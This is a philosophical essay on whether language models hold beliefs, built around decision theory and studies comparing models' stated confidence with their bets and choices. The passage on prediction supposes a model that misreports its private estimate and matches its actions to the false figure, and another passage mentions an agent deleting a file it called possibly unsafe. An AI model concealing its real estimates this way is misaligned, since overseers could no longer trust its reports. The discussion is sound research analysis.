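A dog cannot say why it thinks there is food in the cupboard, but people credit it with the belief because it scratches only at that door and loses interest once someone shows it the empty shelves. Most theories of belief give action similar importance, and on Ramsey's and Stalnaker's accounts, guiding action is almost all a belief does.

The philosopher Galen Strawson argued in *Mental Reality* (1994) that a creature could have beliefs without being disposed to behave in any way. He imagined the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and have thoughts, feelings and hopes about the weather but cannot act. Many readers will agree that they have beliefs, but probably because the story gives them a rich inner life. A thin account leaves out that inner life, so it depends more on action. Without consciousness or action, only inference would separate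 a belief from stored information.

A completely paralysed person is an easier case, since her beliefs would guide her movements if she recovered. But a defender of machine belief has to be careful with this kind of conditional, because a paper road map would guide a car if an engineer built a navigation system around it, and the map has no beliefs. The relevant question is how the system as built would behave if any obstacles were removed, not what someone could turn it into.

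### Why a belief needs an aim

A belief leads to action only in combination with something the system is trying to achieve. In decision theory, an agent with evidence x chooses the action a that has the highest expected utility,

Σ_θ P(θ | x) · u(a, θ),

where θ stands for the ways the world might be, P is the agent's degree of belief in each, and u is how good it would be to do a if θ were the case. Suppose the robot has time to look in one place, and its credence that the pills are in the drawer is 0.75. If finding them is worth 1 and nothing else matters, the drawer is worth 0.75 and the cupboard 0.25. If opening the drawer would also wake the client, at a cost of 0.6, the drawer is worth only 0.15 and the robot should try the cupboard. An observer who sees it go to the cupboard might wrongly conclude that it thinks the pills are there.

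Economists who study people's beliefs often avoid this problem by assuming that people prefer more money to less. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, think such assumptions are hard to justify for a language model. They leave its utilities mostly open. Their main restriction is that u can depend on the action and the state of the world, but not directly on the evidence. Without that restriction, an observer could explain any behaviour by supposing that the system likes to do whatever it does when it sees that evidence. For instance, the observer could say that the timer robot likes being at the second drawer at eight, without mentioning the pills.

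### Whether producing text is acting

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, connects the word "belief" with a particular kind of scene. Someone asks whether a pot over there is full of water. Another person goes to look, and what she finds changes what she says and does. Shanahan regards scenes like this as the word's original home. He describes a series of systems that come progressively closer to it:

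1. A bare language model only computes probabilities for the next token, and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Shanahan thinks it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in it, but misleading to speak of its beliefs.
2. A chatbot adds a loop that picks one token after another and another loop that alternates with the user. This system does something, so we can talk about its behaviour.
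3. A multimodal system also takes in images.
4. A system with tools can retrieve web pages or run code.
5. A robot, or an avatar in a virtual world, can move around, look at things and handle them.

Shanahan thinks that at each step people need fewer caveats when they use the word "belief". He thinks they still need some even for a chatbot with human-level conversation, because it cannot go and look in the pot. His point is about how to use the word, and he explicitly rejects reading it as a claim that a chatbot cannot have beliefs because it is "just" a next-token predictor.

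Someone on the telephone cannot look in the pot either, but she can believe that it is full because her friend told her, although she has looked into many other pots. The scene may explain how people come to have the word "belief", but it does not show that every believer must be able to take part in such a scene. Shanahan's series is more useful as a guide to how much behaviour there is to interpret.

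People can act by using words, for example to promise, warn or lie, and someone who could communicate only by typing could do all of these. A system's text counts as action in the sense that matters for belief only if it serves some aim of the system and the supposed belief helps explain why the system produced it. It is not enough for the text to have effects, as when a user takes a tablet on a chatbot's advice, because a thermometer reading can also lead a nurse to give someone a tablet.

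Suppose a model writes that the pills are in the cupboard. It may take them to be there and aim to inform the user, or it may take those words to be a likely continuation and aim only to continue the text. The two explanations predict the same sentence in most conversations, but they predict different sentences when the likely continuation is false, for example when the user's message is full of mistakes that other people would repeat. If the model keeps answering correctly in such conversations, we have some reason to prefer the first explanation. Its text is then much more like an assertion, even though the model cannot act physically.

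### The library and the librarian

If a language model is a cultural technology, like a library, we can explain its text without attributing aims or beliefs to it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this idea in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* before they criticise it. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The word on a photocopy of the page refers to him too, even if the page fell into the machine by accident, because the copy comes from the biographer's original. They call the copy's reference derivative. Basic reference comes only from something that has beliefs, desires and intentions, so if a language model is like a library, all its reference must be derivative.

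The fact that models write new sentences does not by itself refute the library view. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence. It might turn a sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of a sentence that a person wrote. A program that picked words at random could produce the same sentence only by a fluke. Language models are closer to the name-replacing program. They produce intelligible text because their training text was intelligible, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

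New names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably no one in the training data had used it for him. If the model intended the name to stand for him, that would explain both this text and its answers to further questions about Marion Starlight.

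A defender of the library view could look for the necessary intention in some human being instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers in training. But a model without that training could probably do the task too.
- The developers. But one team could build a model to converse and another could build the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first model's words had meaning.
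- The user who wrote the prompt. But a random process might have produced the same prompt.
- The reader. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising, but it needs some way to explain why letters blown in the sand have no meaning, since a reader would understand them equally well.

Their evidence comes from only one kind of task. They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, but they assume that models can do this and do not test it. They conclude only that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that language models have beliefs. Suppose someone gives interpretationism a probability of 0.4. She thinks the new names raise the probability that models have beliefs from 0.5 to 0.8 if interpretationism is true, and leave it at 0.1 if it is false. Her overall probability rises from 0.4 × 0.5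 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38, but she still thinks it more likely than not that models have no beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein applied both interpretationist and representationalist standards and reached no firm conclusion about action. They did find some encouraging evidence, particularly from strategic games.

### What tools change

With the right tools, a language model can take part in something like Shanahan's scene. A coding agent might write a program on the assumption that a file contains dates, run it, get an error, open the file, find that it contains names and rewrite the program. Opening the file serves the same purpose as looking in the pot, and a thin account has no obvious reason to require that the thing being checked be a physical object.

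Many agents also keep written notes of what they have observed and plan to do. *AI Wellbeing* argues that because designers intend the sentences in these notes to work as beliefs and desires do in common-sense psychology, Lewis's form of functionalism predicts more or less directly that language agents can have beliefs and desires. But the notes may not work as the designers intend. If an agent's notes contain the sentence "The pills are in the drawer" but the agent plans its route without consulting them, that sentence is no more a belief than the unread camera footage was.

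Tools also let observers compare what a system says with what it does. An agent may write that it is unsure whether a file is safe to delete and then delete it without checking. A tool lets an agent find things out, but the agent still has to adjust to what it finds. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* examines whether models can predict their own success at a task. All the models were overconfident, although most predicted success better than chance. Several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps, even though the results so far should have helped them judge better.

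### From a probability to a bet

Degrees of belief make it possible to compare words and actions more exactly. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.30 that a patient has chronic kidney disease. Someone then offers it a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. The bet is worth

0.30 × 4 − 0.70 × 1 = +0.50

points on average, so a model that wants points should take it. If the bet gains only 2 points, it is worth 0.30 × 2 − 0.70 = −0.10, and the model should decline.

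A bet that gains r if it wins and loses 1 if it loses has an expected value of pr − (1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. This is zero when p = 1/(r + 1), so the model should accept the bet whenever its degree of belief in winning is above that threshold.

| Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Threshold | Average value at 0.30 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | −0.10 | Decline |
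| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | +0.50 | Accept |
| 9 | 1 | 1/10 | +2.00 | Accept |
| 19 | 1 | 1/20 | +5.00 | Accept |

The same thresholds apply to decisions that do not look like bets. If missing a case of kidney disease is four times as bad as testing a healthy patient, a doctor should order the test whenever the probability of disease is at least 1/5. So a system with a stable degree of belief and the aim its instructions give it should make the same choice about a patient however someone presents the decision.

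### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used decisions like these to test whether it is useful to describe models as having beliefs. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains. In the first, the models judged whether real patients from an American health survey had chronic kidney disease. In the second, the models read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they read descriptions of social science experiments and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

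Each domain had 500 cases, and each model gave 16 outputs per case. One was a numerical probability, two were choices from five categories such as "somewhat likely", and 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One of these decisions was plain, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 came from presenting each of the four thresholds in the table in three ways: as an instruction to act above a certain probability, as a bet, and as a choice in which one kind of error was several times as bad as the other.

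Smolin and Wilder then supposed that behind all 16 outputs for a case there was a single hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that, for instance, the patient has the disease. The probability that the model reports varies around z. For each decision, the chance that the model says yes is

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are numbers fitted to that decision. Because β must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is as likely to say yes as no when logit(z) = −α/β. If t is the value of z at that point, the formula is equivalent to

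odds of yes = (odds of z / odds of t)^β,

where the odds of p are p / (1 − p). Take a model with z = 0.30 that faces the bet with a threshold of 0.20. If β is 4, the odds of accepting are (0.429 / 0.25)⁴, or about 8.6 to 1, so it accepts about 90 percent of the time. It accepts the bet with a threshold of 1/3 about 35 percent of the time. If β is 20, the figures are almost 100 percent and about 4 percent. A large β describes a model that acts almost strictly on its threshold, and a small β describes one whose choices are only loosely related to its degree of belief.

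The researchers fitted these numbers on one set of cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they estimated z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict all 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. They measured concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be 0.5 with guessing. It was between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models, and the paper's introduction gives a figure above 0.90 for the most capable ones. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the highly capable models' outputs. Weaker models were much less predictable.

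Because a single hidden number might still be too simple a description, Smolin and Wilder tried giving each case two hidden numbers, and separately allowed more flexible relations between z and the decisions. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. They also tested whether the formula carried over to new settings by fitting it to two ways of presenting a decision and predicting the third, fitting it to two domains and predicting the third, or doing both together. Predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became significantly worse for the others.

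For the best models, the reported probability alone provided over 90 percent of the above-chance power to predict decisions that all the other outputs provided together. If such a model reports 0.30 for a patient, that number is a good guide to the model's decisions about the patient. A weak model's report is a much poorer guide, and the model's decisions are also less consistent with each other.

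### Framing effects and reasoning

Weaker models often required a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in another way. A model might therefore report 0.30 and decline the bet that gains 4, although that bet is favourable at anything above 0.20. The model may still believe what it reported. If it regularly accepts such bets when it reports 0.50 or more, its threshold for betting may just be around 0.40, and an observer who knows this can still predict what it will do. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that they do not hold as exact probabilities. They also point out that reluctance to bet might reflect risk aversion, which concerns aims as much as beliefs.

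These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models, whose thresholds were also closest to those in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, followed the instructions more closely than Qwen3 32B did, and Gemma 3 4B did worst of the three. The trend suggests that more capable models come closer to forming one estimate and applying the stated rule to it, but it does not prove that they carry out those two steps internally.

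The estimate can also change while a model reasons. To study this, Smolin and Wilder ran a branching experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each domain. They had each model reason about each case five separate times without asking it for a number. They then had the model continue from each piece of reasoning five separate times, asking for a probability each time. This produced 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers for each model in each domain.

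Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = (variance between pieces of reasoning) / (total variance for the case).

If the average answer varies between pieces of reasoning with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the answers after any one piece vary around their average with the same standard deviation, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5. Smolin and Wilder typically found values around 0.5, so the shared reasoning explained about half the variance in the answers.

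They then generated 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and asked for all 16 outputs after each piece. Outputs that followed the same piece of reasoning predicted one another better than they predicted outputs that followed a different piece, sometimes by a wide margin. Predictions across different pieces were still better than chance. It can therefore make sense to attribute a degree of belief to one instance of a model that another lacks, although the two will often be similar.

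### When reports and actions disagree

Earlier studies found much larger gaps between what models report and what they do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model how confident it was in its answers to questions about future events, then showed it market prices for the same events and had it bet an imaginary 100 dollars. No model bet in the direction its confidence implied in more than 79 percent of cases, and the GPT models bet the wrong way more than half the time. Most of the models had no difficulty with a practice bet on a fair coin, so they could do the arithmetic.

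A model might simply bet on whichever outcome it thinks more likely. It could still pass the coin test, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. But if it gives an event a probability of 0.70 and the market price implies 0.90, it would choose the wrong side. The better bet is against the event, since by the model's own estimate a 10-cent stake has a 30 percent chance of returning a dollar. The models' bets were also consistent with one another. When Pal and colleagues changed how much the models were supposed to value larger winnings, the bets hardly changed direction. The bets may have followed some stable estimate that the questions about confidence did not measure.

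In one of the two experiments that did not involve prices, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool they were told was reliable. They searched more when their confidence was low, but the relation was only moderate, and it was close to zero for some combinations of model and measurement. In the other experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models tended to keep the answers they were more confident of, but they often gave up confident answers and defended doubtful ones.

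A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the answers in which it has 70 percent confidence are correct. Across the experiments, the average correlation between a model's calibration and how consistently it acted on its confidence was only 0.17. Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and suspect that both are partly right. The methods for measuring confidence may miss the estimate the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed estimate at all. Only the second explanation would count against attributing a degree of belief to the model.

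Deciding when not to answer seems to be a separate difficulty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and no answer earns 0. A model with a confidence of 0.70 should not answer, because it would lose half a point on average (0.70 − 0.30 × 4 = −0.50). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' reported confidence was often informative, but that they mostly kept answering even when the penalties were high, and so did worse than if they had acted on the confidence they reported.

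Kumaran (2026) studied a related choice in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Four models without special training in reasoning answered a question and reported their confidence, then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their reported confidence was more closely related to whether they gave the answer than to whether it was correct. This is compatible with the finding about penalties, because reported confidence can track which answers a model is more likely to give even if the model gives answers far too readily overall.

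Yamin and colleagues looked for a subtler mismatch, using GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models had to diagnose heart disease, diabetes or the causes of fever or crying in children, and could decline to do so. In a separate conversation, they reported a probability for the same patient. If that probability reflects everything the model has worked out about the patient, also knowing the model's decision shouldn't help predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model reports 0.30 for 100 patients, 30 of whom have heart disease, and diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If 18 of those 40 have it, but only 12 of the other 60 do, the diagnoses contain information that the reported probabilities left out.

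All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but the strongest models' reports left out little information. When the researchers predicted patients' conditions from the reports, adding the model's decision reduced the error by about 5 percent on average for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, compared with about 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a higher reported probability moved the models towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. It clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six showed no clear increase, and in one, Llama on the fever task, the choices moved in the opposite direction.

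Freedman and Toni also found a gap when they compared models' choices with the attribute each model said had mattered most. In one version, the models chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and ease of adherence. They estimated how much weight each model gave each attribute from its choices. If efficacy has a weight of 1.0 and safety 0.8, a drug that is two levels better on efficacy and one level worse on safety scores 1.2 higher than the other (2.0 − 0.8), so the model should prefer it, mainly because of its efficacy.

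The estimated weights predicted 80.4 percent of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the most influential one only 61.0 percent of the time. In some mismatches, two attributes were nearly tied, and disagreement fell to 11 percent in the quarter of cases where the leading attribute was clearest. In 314 cases where the named attribute differed from the one identified from past choices, Freedman and Toni removed information about one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute identified from past choices changed the model's decision in 59.2 percent of cases, compared with 36.0 percent for the attribute the model had named.

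Freedman and Toni conclude that the models had only a weak form of "superficial belief", limited to the kind of decision tested. The weights could also reflect beliefs or preferences. A model that gives safety a large weight may believe that safety contributes most to patients' health, or it may prefer safe drugs. Freedman and Toni prompted the models to choose whatever would most improve patients' outcomes over five years, which supports the first interpretation if the models adopted that aim.

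The strongest models in these studies generally show smaller mismatches than the weakest, although Pal and colleagues found some exceptions. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best one, whereas Smolin and Wilder fitted a separate threshold to each decision in their main analysis. Under the second method, a model could count as predictable even if it regularly made the same mistake. Such a model may have a stable degree of belief, but people can't rely on it to bet correctly.

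### What successful prediction can establish

In a blog post on the psychology of language models, Wilder agrees with Dennett that predictable behaviour is evidence of belief only when we predict it by treating the system as at least roughly rational. In Wilder's study with Smolin, part of this standard is that a higher z must make "yes" more likely.

Even so, a simple program could pass a version of the test. Hospital software might compute a patient's risk of kidney disease from age and blood pressure, then derive all 16 outputs from that figure. A single hidden number would then predict every output perfectly. But as with the timer robot, attributing a belief to the software would add nothing to the short, exact description we already have. The software also could not play Werewolf or judge an experiment. The evidence about language models is stronger because the same relation between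 z and their decisions holds across different subjects and wordings, and nobody has a comparably simple description of how they produce their answers.

People have beliefs that they have never considered. In Dennett's example, most people believe that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, although the thought has probably never occurred to them. If being disposed to reach the same answer whenever the question arises is enough for belief in their case, a language model's settled tendency to reach similar estimates about a patient could be enough too. A critic might object that the model has no belief about the patient until someone asks, and merely works out an answer each time. The branching experiment partly supports this objection, because the answer depends on the reasoning that comes before it. Where different reasoning leads to very different estimates, there is less reason to attribute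 a belief before the reasoning starts.

According to Yamin and colleagues, passing their tests would show that a system behaves exactly like some nearly rational agent who holds the reported belief. They describe this as closer to failing to refute the report than to proving it, because a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass by misreporting its belief and choosing its actions to match. Suppose a model privately estimates a patient's risk at 0.60 but consistently speaks and acts as if it were 0.30. An interpretationist who saw only this behaviour would attribute the lower figure, while a representationalist would want to look for the higher one in the model's activations. Both would learn more from situations where the pretence put the model at a disadvantage or the model had no reason to keep it up.

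Prediction is also limited by the actions that researchers have tested. In Smolin and Wilder's study, a model "accepts" a bet by choosing an option in a text prompt, and it gains and loses no real points. Each decision is a single choice about one unknown fact, and the prompt already contains the relevant information. An agent that has to find a patient's records, decide which tests to order and change its plan when the results arrive would give researchers much richer behaviour to study. Smolin and Wilder name tasks beyond single decisions as an important next step.

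## Are representation, inference and action enough?

An agent that found a patient's records, ordered tests and changed its plan when the results arrived would perform all three functions, but it would be a believer only if those functions are sufficient for belief. Some critics think this standard is too easy to meet, because very simple devices seem to meet it. Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, uses "liberalism" to mean ascribing mental properties to things that lack them. Other critics think even a sophisticated machine would lack something a believer needs, such as consciousness or a mind organised like a human one.

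### Thermostats

McCarthy chose the thermostat partly to provoke people who regard talk of machine beliefs as intellectually sloppy. His thermostat turns the heating off when the room is a degree warmer than the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree colder, and changes nothing in between. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He does not ascribe to it any belief about the weather, or even about whether the heating is on.

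These beliefs come from observation, do not conflict, and lead to action that suits the goal. McCarthy admits that the thermostat does no reasoning, and that ascribing beliefs to it helps only modestly because engineers understand it perfectly well without them. The main benefit is generality, since "it believes the room is too cold" can describe a thermostat whether it uses a metal strip or an electronic sensor.

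The thermostat has a simple representation of the temperature and acts on it, but it lacks inferential integration, because "too cold" never combines with another state to yield a third. On an account that requires all three functions, it therefore has no beliefs. On Stalnaker's formula, it does have beliefs if we grant it a desire for a room at the right temperature. On Goldstein and Lederman's version of interpretationism, it probably doesn't, since the best theory of its behaviour describes a switch.

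However, inference is easy to add. McCarthy's house had a thermostat on each floor, and one day it became too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, but the cause was a stuck valve. He then imagined a better system that would know whether its actions had succeeded. It could combine a record that it had closed the valve with a record that the rooms were still getting warmer, conclude that the valve was stuck, and shut off the heating for the whole house. This would take only a few lines of code. A heating controller can therefore have a little representation, inference and action, and defenders of a thin account have to say whether that is enough for belief.

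Dennett, in *True Believers*, gives a reason to think that representation, inference and action are not enough. For the sake of argument, he grants a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but he says it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism could be connected to a water tank or a train, where it would regulate the water level or the speed. We can therefore say only that the thermostat believes some A is too F or too G. Its single sensor and single switch give it too few connections to the world for its states to have rich content.

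Dennett then imagines giving the device more connections to its surroundings, such as an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people. An engineer could not simply move this device to a water tank, because most of what it detects would make no sense there. With each new connection, fewer interpretations fit its states. McCarthy would not disagree about the facts, since he says that a thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold". The ascription is in our language, and the thermostat has nothing corresponding to each word.

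One might object that the difference between thermostats and people lies only in the observer, since an engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs and sufficiently clever Martians could predict people from physics alone. Dennett replies that these Martians could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors and still not notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Thermostats with different mechanisms also share a pattern, but we can describe it without mentioning beliefs, by saying that they turn the heating on below the set temperature.

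His standard does exclude some things, such as a lectern. A lectern behaves just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. But we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit, so ascribing them doesn't help us predict anything new.

### ELIZA

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes how Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA worked. It searched the user's message for keywords and ranked them, so "My father is afraid of everybody" produced a reply about fathers, not everybody. It swapped "you" and "I" to turn statements into questions. It also stored some sentences that contained "my". A user who typed "My boyfriend made me come here" and later typed something with no keywords might get a question about whether the later message had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there.

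ELIZA stores a sentence and uses it in only one way, although the reply sounds as though the program remembers a fact about the user. These rules would not let it answer if she asked who had brought her there. If she said she had made the story up, it could still bring up the boyfriend. So it fails Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, which require consistent answers to direct questions and some use of the proposition elsewhere. Interpretationists can also exclude it, because a list of its keywords predicts its replies better than attributing beliefs to it would. Whether it has a quasi-belief in Chalmers's sense depends on how much consistent behaviour an interpretation needs, and a single well-placed question about the boyfriend provides very little of it.

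ELIZA is therefore a weak counterexample to thin accounts, but it shows how easily people can mistake a machine for a believer. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block concludes that whether a machine thinks cannot depend on its ability to convince a human judge, since its success depends partly on how suspicious the judge is and how much the judge knows about machines.

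### Block's lookup table

Block also imagines a program that no amount of questioning would expose. English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of conversations that people could type in an hour. Suppose a very large team writes down every such conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by always answering as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine then works as follows:

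1. The user types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The user types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

Block's machine will reply sensibly to anything, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

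Nobody could build this machine, because it would have to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable to serve as a counterexample, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

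Block's argument concerns intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason, but it is easy to adapt to belief. Suppose a user tells the machine that a nurse has moved the pills from the drawer to the cupboard. If he later asks where they are, it will say they are in the cupboard, and if he asks whether they are still in the drawer, it will say no. The machine meets the conditions for belief* and quasi-belief. It also meets Dennett's, because the best way to predict its answers is to treat it as a rational speaker who believes what the user said. Block argues that one could extend the method to a robot whose senses can distinguish only finitely many situations in a given time, so requiring physical action would not exclude such a machine.

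The machine's only internal state is its place in a list of conversations. That place carries information about everything the user has typed, but no part of it separately represents where the pills are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similarly unstructured imaginary organism, in which the state that indicates P has nothing in common internally with the state that indicates "P and Q". A system built this way needs a separate state for every combination of facts. Thirty yes-or-no facts have 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion, while a system with a record for each fact needs only thirty records and some rules for combining them. The lookup table never combines anything, because the programmers made all the inferences in advance.

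The size of the table also shows why a language model cannot be one. A model with 70 billion weights can store only a minute fraction of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so it has to compute most of its replies in a way that needs less storage. It may still have memorised the answers to common questions, which is why tests with implanted facts and unfamiliar cases are useful.

### Accepting the result or adding a condition

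A defender of a purely behavioural account can accept that the lookup table would have beliefs but say this doesn't matter, because no such machine will ever exist. Dennett maintains that his criterion only seems shallow, and that it severely constrains the internal structure of a genuine believer. This is plausible in practice, since a system of reasonable size could hardly sustain such varied and sensible behaviour without complex internal states. But on this view internal complexity is a reliable sign of belief, not part of what belief is, so Block's objection to the definition remains unanswered.

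The alternative is to add a condition about internal processes. Block considers requiring an intelligent system to produce sensible replies without its use of resources growing exponentially, as it would if each further step in a task took ten times as much computation. He thinks this gives up the behavioural account, since it refers to what happens inside the system. He also finds it unclear whether the system must avoid exponential growth altogether, which people might not manage, or only postpone it long enough to pass a test, which some version of the table might do.

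Most representationalists would gladly give up the behavioural account, and a thin account can exclude the table by requiring inferential integration, without Block's proposed condition, provided that the system's own states do the combining. Philosophers had an independent reason to require this, because it also explains why people do not believe the rules of grammar that their minds store. The requirement does not mean that every believer must think as humans do. As Block observes, we can deny that one kind of process produces intelligence without claiming that only one kind can.

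Another of Block's examples is harder for this version to handle. A computer calculates how every particle in a philosopher's body would move and uses the result to make a robot behave exactly as she would. Block thinks the computer is only calculating particle paths, not doing philosophy. But the calculation reproduces the causal relations among the philosopher's brain states, including those by which one belief leads to another. A functionalist can reasonably say that the simulation has beliefs and that the robot therefore has them too, or at least that this case is much less clear than the lookup table.

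### When a state is partly a belief

Another response is to deny that there is a sharp line between believers and everything else. On this view, a thermostat's state may only partly qualify as a belief, however reliable it is. Partly qualifying as a belief is different from having a degree of belief, or credence. For example, a woman may fully believe that the probability of rain is 0.3.

Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them towards deeper water and away from oxygen, which is toxic to them. The magnets represent the direction of safe water in a minimal sense, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske denied that the bacteria have full beliefs, because they lack a complex set of representations and do not learn by association. He thought that exactly how rich such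 a set must be was a question about where to draw a verbal boundary, not a deep question about the nature of things.

People can also be in between believing something and not believing it. In *Against dispositionalism* (2017), Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss several of Schwitzgebel's examples. A mother says that her son does not smoke marijuana, but feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. A driver reads that a bridge will be closed, but sets off towards it and remembers the closure only as he approaches. Schwitzgebel thinks each of them has some of a believer's dispositions and lacks others, and that once we have described these dispositions there is nothing more to find out. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he presents such cases as a problem for representationalism, because a representation seems to be either stored or not.

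Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that storing a representation is different from having access to it. The driver has stored the fact about the bridge but fails to retrieve it in time. The mother may have stored two conflicting beliefs in separate fragments of memory, and each belief affects her in different situations. Access can vary, for example, in how easily a process can use the representation and in how many processes can use it. On this view, the cases seem unclear because we have not been told enough about what is going on inside the person, and further experiments could often settle them.

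The same disagreement arises over the model that used Slocum and colleagues' false law of gravity to solve problems but rejected that law when criticising a text. A dispositionalist can call the model an in-between believer. A representationalist would want to know whether it had stored both the true law and the false one, and which tasks activated each.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that response times can reveal which beliefs a person has stored. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than she confirms that there are fewer than 127, which she has to infer. Researchers could not apply this test directly to a language model, because the model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. They could instead compare how often the model answers each question correctly with and without writing out its reasoning.

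Treating belief as a matter of degree works well for the heating controller, which performs each function to a small degree. It works less well for the lookup table, which behaves perfectly but has no inferential integration. Calling the table half a believer would hide the contrast that makes it puzzling. A graded account should therefore separately describe how far a system performs each function and how wide a range of subjects and situations that performance covers, without combining these into a single score.

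### Is consciousness missing?

A thin account that requires inferential integration excludes the lookup table, but not every machine without an inner life. Some philosophers think that this is the real problem, and that a system without consciousness cannot fully believe anything. Schwitzgebel's view supports an argument of this form:

1. To believe that p is to have the pattern of dispositions characteristic of believing that p.
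2. Dispositions to have certain conscious experiences are an important part of that pattern.
3. A machine without consciousness has no such dispositions.
4. Therefore, a machine without consciousness is at best an in-between believer.

Premise 2 allows a believer to be unconscious at times. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that her train leaves at nine, because she would feel surprised if she woke and read that it had left at eight. *AI Wellbeing* rejects the premise, arguing that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs without being sure whether they were conscious. It also questions whether experience explains anything about belief that dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states do not already explain.

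Schwitzgebel thinks that belief attributions should also track people's inner lives, and points to someone who says that p while silently thinking that p is false. A thin theorist can reply that the silent thought is also a functional state, which a functional account can count because it might affect what the person writes in a diary, for example, or how they bet. Schwitzgebel can insist that we care about the silent thought itself as well as its effects. We do care about our friends' silent thoughts, but this does not show that experience is part of belief. We also care about our friends' happiness when we ask what they believe about their jobs, and their happiness is not part of that belief. The example of the aliens is not decisive either. We might be confident about their beliefs only because we assume that they are probably conscious, and people's intuitions differ about beings that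 behave normally but definitely have no experiences.

A second argument claims that unconscious states cannot have the right kind of content. John Searle defended an influential version in 1990. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief presents its object in a particular way. A person can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains H₂O.
2. Facts about behaviour and causal relations never fully determine how a state presents its object.
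3. Conscious experience can determine this.
4. Therefore, a state has the content of a belief only if it is conscious or could become conscious.

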